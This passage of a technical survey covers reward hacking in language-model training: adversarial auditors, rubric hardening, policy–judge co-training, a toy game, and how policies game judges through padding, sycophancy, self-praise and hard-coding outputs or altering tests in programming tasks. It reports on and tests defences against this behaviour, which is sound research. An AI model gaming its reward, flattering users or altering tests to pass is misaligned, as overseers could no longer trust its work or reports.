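$$R + \lambda \log A - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term rewards the attacker for a high score from the judge, the middle term rewards it for escaping detection, and the last is the usual KL penalty. With the paper's $\lambda$ of 0.5, an answer that the auditor rates 89% likely to be genuine loses 0.06 points, compared with 0.78 at 21% and 2.3 at 1%. This gives the attacker a strong incentive to avoid obvious exploits and look for ones that the auditor cannot yet recognise.

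**Choosing the negative examples.** The auditor needs examples of both kinds. For genuine answers, Beigi and colleagues used the preferred answers in the original comparison data, after checking them against measures specific to each task. Exploits are harder to label, because some of the attacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. They ranked the attacker's answers with the formula

$$S = (1 - C)\, G.$$

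$G$ measures how far the attacker's answer outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers:

$$G = \max\left(0,\; \frac{R_{\text{attacker}} - R_{\text{preferred}}}{|R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{rejected}}|}\right).$$

$C$ compares the direction in activation space from the rejected answer to the preferred answer with the direction from the rejected answer to the attacker's. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

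For example, suppose the rejected answer scores 0.5, the preferred answer 0.7 and the attacker's answer 0.9, so that $G = 0.2/0.2 = 1$. If $C$ is 0.9, the attacker's answer has improved in much the same way as the preferred one, and $S$ is only 0.1. If $C$ is 0.1, its score has risen in some other way, so $S$ is 0.9 and the answer is a likely exploit.

An excellent but unfamiliar kind of answer could also get a high $S$, because it too would outscore the preferred answer in a new direction. Training with the formula could therefore lead the auditor to suppress answers like AlphaGo's Move 37.

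Beigi and colleagues tested how much the formula contributes by measuring the chance that the auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit. The chance was 82% with the full formula, 78% when they used only $G$, and 58% when they picked negatives at random. Most of the benefit therefore comes from being suspicious of answers that score much higher than the ones people preferred.

**Keeping the two sides balanced.** As with a GAN, training can fail if either side gets too far ahead. Beigi and colleagues used several measures to prevent this:

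- For the first 200 steps, the auditor updates once for every five updates of the attacker. After that, it updates only while its average estimate for the attacker's recent answers is above 0.5, which means that the attacker is getting past it.
- A store of 1,000 earlier attacks keeps the auditor from forgetting old exploits. It holds attacks that the auditor failed to detect, and when it is full, the ones that the auditor now recognises easily make way for new ones.
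- The attacker trains against a slowly changing average of past auditors. Each update moves this average by 0.5%, so an old version takes about 138 updates to lose half its influence. The attacker therefore cannot profit for long from a momentary weakness in the latest auditor.

Without the initial 200 steps, the final policy's rate of cheating on programming tasks was 25.5% instead of 18.4%. Cutting the store of old attacks to 250 had almost the same effect.

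### The gated reward

Once the auditor is trained, Beigi and colleagues freeze it and train a new policy with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how sharply the gate lowers the scores of suspicious answers. The auditor was tested on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89 on average. The auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. The table shows how much of its score an answer would keep at each of these estimates.

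| $\gamma$ | Genuine answer keeps | Exploit keeps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 21% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 79% | 4.4% | 18 to 1 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.9% | 76 to 1 |

With $\gamma = 2$, the genuine answer's reward falls from 0.91 to 0.72 and the exploit's from 0.89 to 0.04. A larger $\gamma$ widens the ratio between the two rewards but also lowers the reward for good answers more. Beigi and colleagues found that 2 worked best for sycophancy and overlong answers, and 3 for cheating on programming tasks. Above these values, hacking continued to fall but the policies became less useful.

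However, the auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers, depending on the task and the type of error. An exploit that it rates 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and training would favour such exploits over average ones. Reassuringly, the exploits with the highest original scores tended to get slightly lower gated rewards than the rest, so they were not generally the ones the auditor missed.

The gate also changes the ranking of good answers. The rank correlation between genuine answers' original scores and their gated rewards was between 0.58 and 0.75. The policy therefore gets a less consistent signal about which of two good answers is better, which matters if the reward model had ranked them correctly.

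### Results on sycophancy and code

Beigi and colleagues compared their method with several others on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The sycophancy rate measures how often the policy abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees with it. In the programming task, the policy can see the tests its code must pass, and it can cheat by writing the expected outputs into the code or by altering the tests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

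| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Adv-RM | Judge retrained on the attacker's data | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code that passes hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The gated reward removed nearly all the sycophancy that ordinary training had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. It was less successful on code, where the policy cheated about a third as often as under ordinary training but still almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

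GPT-4 decided which programs counted as cheating, so those rates include its mistakes. When Beigi and colleagues tested how well it separated the 500 genuine answers from the 500 exploits, it gave them average scores of 0.78 and 0.34, a narrower gap than the auditor's. The hidden tests are a more objective measure, and on them the gated reward beat ordinary training by only 1.3 percentage points, though a policy can cheat less without solving many more problems.

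The comparison with a retrained judge is the most informative, because both methods used data from the same attacker. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gated reward's advantage to the auditor checking every answer throughout training, whereas a retrained judge is a one-time repair that the policy can eventually get around. But a retrained judge also scores every answer, and the auditor is also frozen while the policy trains. The advantage may instead come from reading the activations, or from the many rounds in which the auditor and attacker adapted to each other before the auditor was frozen.

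Protection also depended on which exploits the attacker had practised. An auditor trained on sycophancy could recognise padding in overlong answers fairly well, and vice versa. Transfer between code gaming and the other two exploits was weaker, with auditors rating a genuine answer above an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. In a test where ordinary training produced a gaming rate of 61.3%, an auditor trained on sycophancy reduced the rate to 48.2%, and one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%.

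The method requires access to the reward model's activations, which rules out judges available only through a company's interface. It also assumes the comparison data are right. If people consistently preferred confident answers that were wrong, such answers would lie in the preferred direction, and the auditor would learn to treat them as genuine.

### Attacking a rubric before training

When the judge works from a rubric, engineers can look for gaps in it and fix them without retraining any model. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this before the policy starts training. In one example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

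Their method starts with a rubric that a language model has written for one prompt, and repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds:

1. The attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect, and it names the defect.
2. A rubric judge checks that the answer does get full marks.
3. A separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
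4. If both checks succeed, a repair model revises the rubric.
5. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to choose between a good and a bad answer on nine sets of existing comparisons. Unrepaired rubrics chose correctly 70.1% of the time on average, the best competing method 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics 77.1%. Repair barely lengthened the rubrics, which went from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests, so the gain came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them.

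It mattered that the attacker wrote out a complete bad answer. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, and the revised rubrics did worse than the originals on two of the nine sets of comparisons. A model that criticises a rubric without an example can invent problems, and the resulting criteria may penalise good answers. A complete answer lets the other models check that the problem exists.

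Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also gave the best result on every measure that adjusts for length or style, which suggests that the policies were not simply writing longer answers. These results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because they do not measure how often the policies gained undeserved credit.

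The repairs also depend on which defects the models can recognise. In the main experiments, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite served as the attacker, the quality judge, the repair model and the reviewer, so a defect it does not recognise will probably survive all seven rounds.

### Who judges the attacker?

All these methods need a way to decide whether an attack has succeeded, and that decision can be wrong. If the attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, it can also hack its own reward. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that rewrites harmful requests so that another model will answer them, and a safety judge that scores the answers. When the attacker's reward depended only on the judge's verdict, it could earn high scores with prompts whose answers strayed from the original request. Zhang and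 colleagues now give the reward only if the rewritten prompt stays similar enough to the original request, which adds a second proxy to guard against hacking of the first.

The judge learns to reject a kind of good answer if engineers label it as an exploit, and it may go on rewarding any exploit they overlook. A labeller can miss many exploits. Human annotators considered 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron judge successful, but Llama 405B agreed on only 24%. A team that relied on Llama 405B alone would have discarded most of the useful attacks. The annotators saw only 50 attacks, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

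Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid much of this difficulty by attacking the judge with edits to existing answers. They take an answer that people have rejected and alter its characters or words until the judge scores it above the preferred answer. They also insert an unrelated sentence into a good answer and count any rise in the score as a failure. Nobody has to reassess the edited answers, because misspellings and irrelevant sentences should not improve an answer. During training, they penalise the judge whenever an altered answer scores higher than the original.

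This makes the labels easy to produce and fairly reliable, but it covers only a narrow range of exploits. A fluent medical answer built around a false claim is not an edited version of another text, and recognising it still requires knowledge of medicine.

### New attackers against a hardened judge

A judge that resists one attacker may still fail against another. Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds, but a different search might still have succeeded. Tamber and colleagues tested this by training 3-billion-parameter judges against one kind of edit and attacking them with others. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

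| Judge trained against | Character and word edits | Swaps guided by the judge's gradients | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Character and word edits | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| A combination | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

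The combination included all three kinds of edit in the table, plus small changes to the judge's numerical representation of the text. It gave the best protection overall, but word swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time. None of the judges had trained against these swaps. They replace words with others that fit the context, so they are probably closer than random misspellings to what a policy would write.

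The attacks were persistent, running for up to 512 steps with 256 candidate edits at each step. Hardening slowed them. The language-model swaps took an average of 83 steps, up from 49. A policy in training also has a limited search, so a judge that is harder to fool can be useful even if a determined attacker would eventually succeed.

Tamber and colleagues found that hardened judges can produce better policies than ordinary ones. In one comparison using Llama-3.1-8B, a language model grader preferred the policy trained with a hardened judge 46% of the time and the one trained with an ordinary judge 40% of the time, and the rest were ties. The hardened judge's policy also stayed closer to its starting point. A more strongly hardened judge was slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting preferences on normal data, but it still produced better policies.

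Go provides an older example of the same problem. Researchers had found that a specially trained adversary could beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, by luring it into a mistake with circular groups of stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new adversaries. Some of the defended programs resisted the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same circular trick. The programs had learned to handle the examples they trained on but not that kind of attack in general, even though Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner.

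Beigi and colleagues expect their frozen auditor to remain reliable because its attacker was explicitly trained to evade it, and ordinary policy training should challenge it less. This is plausible because the policy starts from reasonable answers and the KL penalty keeps it near them. But the gated reward rises with the auditor's estimate, so the policy also gets more reward when it evades the auditor. A stricter test would be to train a new attacker against the frozen auditor, as Tseng and colleagues did with the defended Go programs.

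## What happens when policy and judge keep learning together?

If engineers harden a judge in advance and then freeze it, the policy can still learn to exploit any flaws the hardening missed. In co-training, the policy and the judge both keep changing, and the best behaviour for each depends on what the other is currently doing. The basic problems appear even in a small invented game.

### A game with two exploits

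Suppose a policy can earn reward in three ways. Honest work scores 0.5 on average, because the task is hard and some attempts fail. Padding its answers scores 0.9 and flattering the user scores 0.6, but either exploit scores 0 if the judge has learned to penalise it. The judge is a small network that can penalise only one of the two exploits at a time.

| | Judge penalises padding | Judge penalises flattery |
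|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0 | 0.9 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0 |
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Engineers train the judge on the policy's latest answers, train the policy against the new judge, and repeat. If the judge starts by penalising padding, the policy learns to flatter. The next judge penalises flattery instead of padding, so the policy goes back to padding, the judge goes back to penalising it, and the cycle repeats. This happens even though each update is the best response to the other side's last one. The policy receives an average reward of 0.75 without ever doing any honest work.

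Leave honest work aside for a moment. Neither side then has a fixed choice that is safe from the other, but there is a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random and neither can gain by changing its probabilities. If the judge penalises padding with probability $p$, padding earns $0.9(1-p)$ on average and flattery earns $0.6p$. The two are equal when

$$p = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 0.6,$$

and each exploit then earns 0.36. The same calculation from the judge's side has the policy padding 40% of the time and flattering 60%. The more profitable exploit is the rarer one, because the judge penalises it more often.

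Against this judge, honest work scores 0.5 and beats both exploits, so it becomes the policy's best reply. Any value of $p$ between about 44% and 83% gives this result. In general, if two exploits score $a$ and $b$ when unpenalised, a judge of this kind can make honest work the best reply only if honest work scores more than $ab/(a+b)$. On a harder task where honest work scored 0.3, the policy would score higher by using an exploit, even against the best possible mix.

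More exploits make reward hacking harder to prevent. If ten exploits each score 1 and the judge can penalise only two at a time, each exploit is still worth 0.8 on average. Honest work would have to score more than 0.8 for training to favour it.

### Remembering old exploits

Engineers can keep old exploits in the judge's training data to get protection similar to drawing a judge at random for each answer. Suppose the judge can split its capacity, for example by penalising padding at 60% strength and flattery at 40%. If it trains only on the latest answers, it uses all its capacity to penalise the current exploit. If engineers store both exploits, and each update slightly lowers the score of whichever one scores higher, the judge settles at the 60/40 split and both exploits score 0.36 every time. The policy then has no neglected exploit to switch to, and honest work scores highest.

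Adversarial Reward Auditing keeps its store of 1,000 earlier attacks for the same reason. The store works even better if the judge has the capacity to penalise both exploits at once and was forgetting one penalty only because it no longer saw examples of that exploit, since the judge can then score both at 0.

The judge still needs the store after the policy has switched to honest work, because the latest answers no longer contain exploits and so can't keep the penalties in place. If the penalty for padding drifts below 44% of full strength, padding again gets a higher reward than honest work.

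### How fast each side should learn

The less often engineers update the judge, the longer the policy can earn reward from each exploit. Suppose the policy needs 20 training steps to switch from one exploit to the other. The new exploit then earns reward for 80 steps if engineers update the judge every 100 steps, but for only 5 if they update it every 25.

A judge can also learn too fast, as the discriminator in a GAN can. Suppose it already scores every exploit 0 while only 1% of the policy's answers are honest. With GRPO and 16 answers to a group, about 85% of groups contain no honest answer. Every score in those groups is 0, so the policy learns nothing from them. Once 10% of answers are honest, that share falls to about 19%. If the exploit is padding, a slower judge that began by marking down the worst cases would still rank the answers within a group, and the policy could improve by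 padding less. This argument is based on arithmetic, and the right speed for a real system would have to be found by experiment.

### When one side moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice and the other, the follower, responds to it. Co-training fits this description when one side learns much faster than the other. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies a policy and a learned model of its environment, recommends that the follower learn very quickly and the leader slowly.

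Either the policy or the judge can lead, and *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) gives an algorithm for each case, with a learned reward as the judge. When the policy leads, the reward trains almost to convergence on the current policy's behaviour, and then the policy takes a few steps. When the reward leads, it changes gradually and learns from the whole history of the policy's behaviour, much like the judge with a store.

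In the toy game, a judge that leads can commit to the 60/40 mix, and the policy's best reply is honest work. But if the judge picks one penalty at random for each answer, the policy must not find out which, or it can always choose the other exploit. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect in a game between two language models, where the leader gains nothing by randomising because the second model reads its answer before replying. The judge can avoid the need for secrecy by penalising both exploits at partial strength.

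When the policy leads, the result depends on whether its training takes the judge's reply into account. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out what a policy would maximise if it did. Apart from the usual KL penalty, its effective reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x, y) \rangle.$$

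Here $r$ is the current judge's score. $I(x, y)$ is the change in the judge's parameters from giving this answer slightly more weight in the judge's training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change in those parameters that most increases the policy's average score. Their product is negative if training the judge on the answer would lower that average. In the toy game, padding scores 0.9 now, but a judge that trains on padded answers will soon give them 0. A policy that took this later drop into account would have little reason to start padding.

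Ordinary training leaves out the second term, which makes the toy game cycle. Gauthier and colleagues warn of a worse outcome they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the judge's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces them. In their small-scale experiments, collapse was most likely when the judge lacked the capacity to represent the true objective. They propose adding an approximation of the missing term to the policy's training, and report that this prevented collapse in tests with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

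The derivation assumes that the judge has a single best fit to its data and reaches it after every change in the policy, which is not true of large neural networks. The effect of the extra term also depends on the judge's labels. It discourages exploits when the labels are correct, but if they were wrong in the policy's favour, it would encourage answers that make the next judge more lenient.

### Retraining the judge in rounds

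Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining without any such correction. Their models were small, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold grader. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
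2. The gold model labels the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model trains on the labels.
4. A policy trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

After one round, the policy's gold score became negative once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergences, however the researchers combined the data. Repeated retraining therefore prevented the most severe decline, but some overoptimisation remained.

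Training each reward model on the data from all the rounds so far worked best, but most of the benefit seems to have come from having more labels. The pooled dataset was four times as large by the last round. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new data without increasing the total, the result was only slightly better than with new data alone. These results therefore give only weak support for keeping a store of old exploits.

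Improvements became small after the third round, and the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts a similar pattern. In the earlier example, a second judge would add about 1.2 to the peak gain, a third 0.7 and a fourth 0.5. The comparison is loose because the most successful runs restarted from the original policy each round, whereas the formula assumes that training continues from the previous round's policy.

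Restarting the policy each round was important, because policies that carried on from the previous round did not recover from overoptimisation. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues explain that long training had made the answers less varied, so a better judge had few good alternatives to reward. Engineers may therefore need to go back to an earlier policy as well as correct the judge.

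### Updating the judge at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy and the judge together on mathematics problems with known answers. The judge is a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes as input the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution. At every training step, after the policy is updated, the judge trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem.

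Their method of labelling these pairs depends on the answer-checking program being more reliable when it accepts a solution than when it rejects one. In a test on 1,098 solutions, the program accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it rejected 204 correct solutions, often because it could not extract an answer written in an unusual format. On these figures, if the researchers had used rejected solutions as their incorrect examples, about 28% would have been mislabelled.

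They therefore take only the correct example from the solutions that the program accepts. Another language model makes the incorrect example by rewriting the correct solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the program checks that the rewrite fails. If it passes, the model tries again. The method needs no human labels during training.

With a frozen judge, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120 while its training reward rose to nearly 1.0, a clear sign of reward hacking. With co-training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The table gives the final MATH500 accuracy for the two policies tested.

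| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Frozen judge | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Checking program alone | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Co-trained judge | 58.05% | 34.88% |

Co-training prevented a severe failure, but it gained only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points over using the checking program that supplied the judge's labels alone, with no learned judge. Co-training would be more valuable on tasks without such a program, but there it would need another source of labels.

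The judge that kept learning stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% accuracy on a fixed set of test solutions throughout training. The frozen judge had scored 89.4% on the same kind of test. Ordinary accuracy therefore barely reflected the large difference in how well the two judges resisted reward hacking by the policy.

Another model had made the judge's incorrect examples from correct solutions, so they were also not the policy's own exploits. This suggests that a judge can resist some exploits it hasn't seen, if its training keeps it focused on whether the final answer is right. Hong and colleagues did not test a judge trained on such pairs in advance and then frozen, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from continued updates and how much from the pairs themselves.

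### Rewriting the rubric during training

For open-ended requests, engineers can update the written criteria instead of the judge's parameters. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE*, with a separate rubric for each of 9,000 prompts. Given each prompt and its rubric, GPT-4.1 wrote a reference answer. The researchers kept only the answers that two other leading models both accepted. In a human audit of 200, one failed.

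At each training step, the policy writes a group of answers and an LLM judge scores them against the rubric. The judge then compares the highest-scoring answer with the reference answer. If the policy has met a criterion only by exploiting it, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds one that forbids the exploit. Otherwise, the judge looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a sharper criterion.

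In one case, a user requested a sports broadcast script, but the rubric checked only whether the answer was "a script". The policy wrote a Python program. The reference answer made the mistake obvious, and the judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script. In another case, the rubric called for specific studies on music and plant growth, but the policy got credit for a general discussion. The revised rubric required at least two named studies or experiments.

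An answer that violates any of the added prohibitions scores 0 overall. Without this rule, an answer that violated a prohibition but met the other nine criteria would still score 0.9. The rule also makes a mistaken prohibition more harmful, since good answers that violate it lose their whole reward.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 300 steps and used Gemini 3 Pro to compare its answers with the reference answers. With fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate peaked near step 100 and then declined. With evolving rubrics, it rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three repeated runs. The win rate against answers from a model not used in training also rose steadily over the same period, from 30% to 69%.

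The parts of the method were also tested separately. The table gives scores on InfoBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard 2.0, a set of difficult user requests.

| Rubrics during training | InfoBench | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 81.2 | 2.0 |
| Repaired without a reference answer | 77.4 | 4.4 |
| Repaired with a reference answer | 82.9 | 5.3 |
| Sharpened only | 81.1 | 9.3 |
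| Repaired and sharpened | 83.9 | 10.7 |

On InfoBench, repairing the rubrics without a reference answer was worse than leaving them alone. A check by two stronger models helps explain why. Both agreed with the judge's decisions about hacking 95.2% of the time when the judge had a reference answer, but only 65.3% when it did not. Many of the repairs made without a reference answer probably corrected exploits that did not exist.

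The rubrics change at every step, but a revised rubric applies only when its prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. Meanwhile, the policy can use the same kind of exploit on other prompts. Each training step also takes 41% longer than with fixed rubrics.

### A judge that labels its own data

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, removed the outside source of labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. The idea is that as the policy changes during training, its hidden states carry information about that change that the text alone may not.

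A small added module extracts relevant information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the answer. The weight on this information starts at zero and grows during training. After each policy update, the reward model trains on a pair of answers for each prompt, with the one it scored highest labelled as preferred to the one it scored lowest. This training changes only the added module and the final scoring layer, so it takes little compute.

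A judge can learn something from its own verdicts because the top and bottom answers in a group are easier to tell apart than two typical ones. If the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same spread, it ranks two random answers correctly 75% of the time. When it scores eight answers, the one it scores highest is better than the one it scores lowest about 96% of the time. The judge can therefore use these pairs as fairly reliable labels, as long as its errors are random.

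On a standard set of human-style preferences, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% when it trained alongside one policy and to 78.6% with another. To find out how much the hidden states contributed, Huang and colleagues also retrained just the scoring layer on the reward model's own rankings. The table gives the resulting policies' win rates, adjusted for length in the dialogue task.

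| Reward model | Dialogue (8-billion-parameter policy) | Summaries (2.8-billion-parameter policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Self-labelling without the hidden states improved dialogue but clearly harmed summarising, while R2M improved both. The hidden states evidently supplied useful information, since replacing them with random noise removed the benefit in dialogue. But they come from the policy being judged, and they cannot give the judge information about what people want.

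The method is weakest against the errors that matter most for reward hacking. If the judge greatly overrates an exploit, the exploit will rank first in its group, so the judge will label it as the preferred answer and learn to score it even higher.

### When both sides share an error

The toy game can also settle while the policy is still cheating. Suppose the policy discovers that invented citations score 0.8, while honest work scores only 0.5, and whoever labels the judge's data cannot tell that the citations are invented. The labels agree with the judge's scores, so retraining does not change the judge. The policy does not change either, because honest work would earn less. Reward is high and the circling has stopped, which is also what we would see if the policy had learned the task.

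Wang and colleagues suggest that policies and judges often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. They offer this as part of a hypothesis about reward hacking and do not measure how often it happens. Co-training experiments do suggest where to look for these blind spots, because each method depends on a different source of truth.

| Method | Source of the judge's corrections | Errors that could survive |
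|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | A larger reward model | Anything the larger model also overrates |
| Cooper | A program and a known answer | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| CARE | A reference answer from a stronger model | Flaws in the reference answer, or ones the LLM judge misses in the comparison |
| R2M | The reward model's original training and its own rankings | Anything it already ranks too highly |

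More rounds of training do not make these sources more accurate. To find a shared error, engineers need evidence from outside the loop, such as expert checks on a sample of the highest-scoring answers. If 2% of those answers contained an exploit that the experts could recognise, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time.

The risk is greatest when one model is both policy and judge. This arrangement helps informed oversight, because the judge has all the knowledge that the policy used to write the answer. The judge can also catch careless mistakes. But a false belief that leads the model to write a wrong answer will usually lead it to approve that answer too.

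Suppose a model gives one answer to a medical question 60% of the time and another answer 40% of the time. When it acts as judge, it scores each answer by how likely it thinks that answer is, so the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective raises the first answer's share from 60% to 92%. If the updated model then judges its own answers and is trained again from that point, the share rises above 99.9%. The calculation is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong, so this kind of self-judging makes the model more accurate on questions where it already favoured the correct answer, and almost certain of its mistakes on the rest.

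## How do policies game a learned judge?

Some errors survive co-training because nothing in the training loop can label them, so it helps to know which errors a judge is likely to make. Most known cases of reward gaming have one of three causes. The judge may rely on a surface feature that usually goes with quality, such as length, agreement with the user or a confident tone. It may give an answer a higher score because the answer claims to be correct. Or it may give a high score to a meaningless input unlike anything in its training data.

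### Surface features that go with quality

A judge that cannot check an answer's content has to rely on surface features such as tone. Suppose half of a policy's answers sound confident and 80% of those are correct, while only 50% of the hesitant ones are. A judge that accepts only the confident answers is using a real correlation between confidence and correctness. But training against this judge makes the policy sound confident all the time. The judge then accepts every answer, which doubles the reward, although only 65% of the answers are correct, the same share as before.

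A policy can also game a learned judge by writing longer answers or agreeing with the user. Both features can predict good ratings in the comparison data, because thorough answers tend to be longer and users are often right. They stop predicting quality once the policy adds them to every answer. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, summaries doubled in length, and in experiments by Beigi and colleagues, ordinary training doubled the rate of sycophancy.

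Real judges have many such preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known preferences to a judge one at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the score from a rubric judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. The feature was a set of particular words, a particular layout, phrases that wish the reader well, or open self-praise. They recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the bonus began to rise at the expense of the rubric score.

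Wang and colleagues tested each feature on two sets of prompts. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the feature, which took between 68 and 478 training steps. They compared the number of steps with an odds ratio measured in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If a feature appears in half of the successful answers (odds of 1) and a third of the unsuccessful ones (odds of ½), the odds ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers. The table gives the results for prompts that test instruction following.

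| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On medical prompts, the three features that the policy exploited had odds ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57, and hacking began at steps 68, 91 and 460 respectively. A likely explanation is that as the policy improves, it produces the features common to good answers more often, and soon often enough for the bonus to take effect. The pattern suggests that a policy will exploit the features most closely tied to quality earliest, although there were only six runs and a real judge's preferences are less regular than a fixed bonus.

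A feature found late can still reduce performance the most. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Generic criteria and Rubric Dropout

Many rubrics contain generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across thousands of prompts. A policy may satisfy that criterion every time by opening with a bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

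Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed policies gaming a learned judge during training on medical and scientific rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the policy on a separate benchmark to give a "gold" score. For a medical policy with 8 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The science policy's gold score fell 22 points from its peak, and many of its late answers consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

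Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all the answers to one prompt against the same reduced rubric, because otherwise two identical answers could get different scores. The method requires no retraining of the judge and no extra calls to it. The table gives the average gold score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy size (parameters) | Medical: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
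|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The best score during each run was about the same with and without dropout, and the 8-billion-parameter science policy still fell 16 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped. The training judge still wrongly credited 29.5% of the criteria in that run, down from 37.3%. The advantage of dropping half the criteria lasted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the training prompts, so dropout did more than postpone the decline. Like Adv-RM, it mainly gives engineers a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop training.

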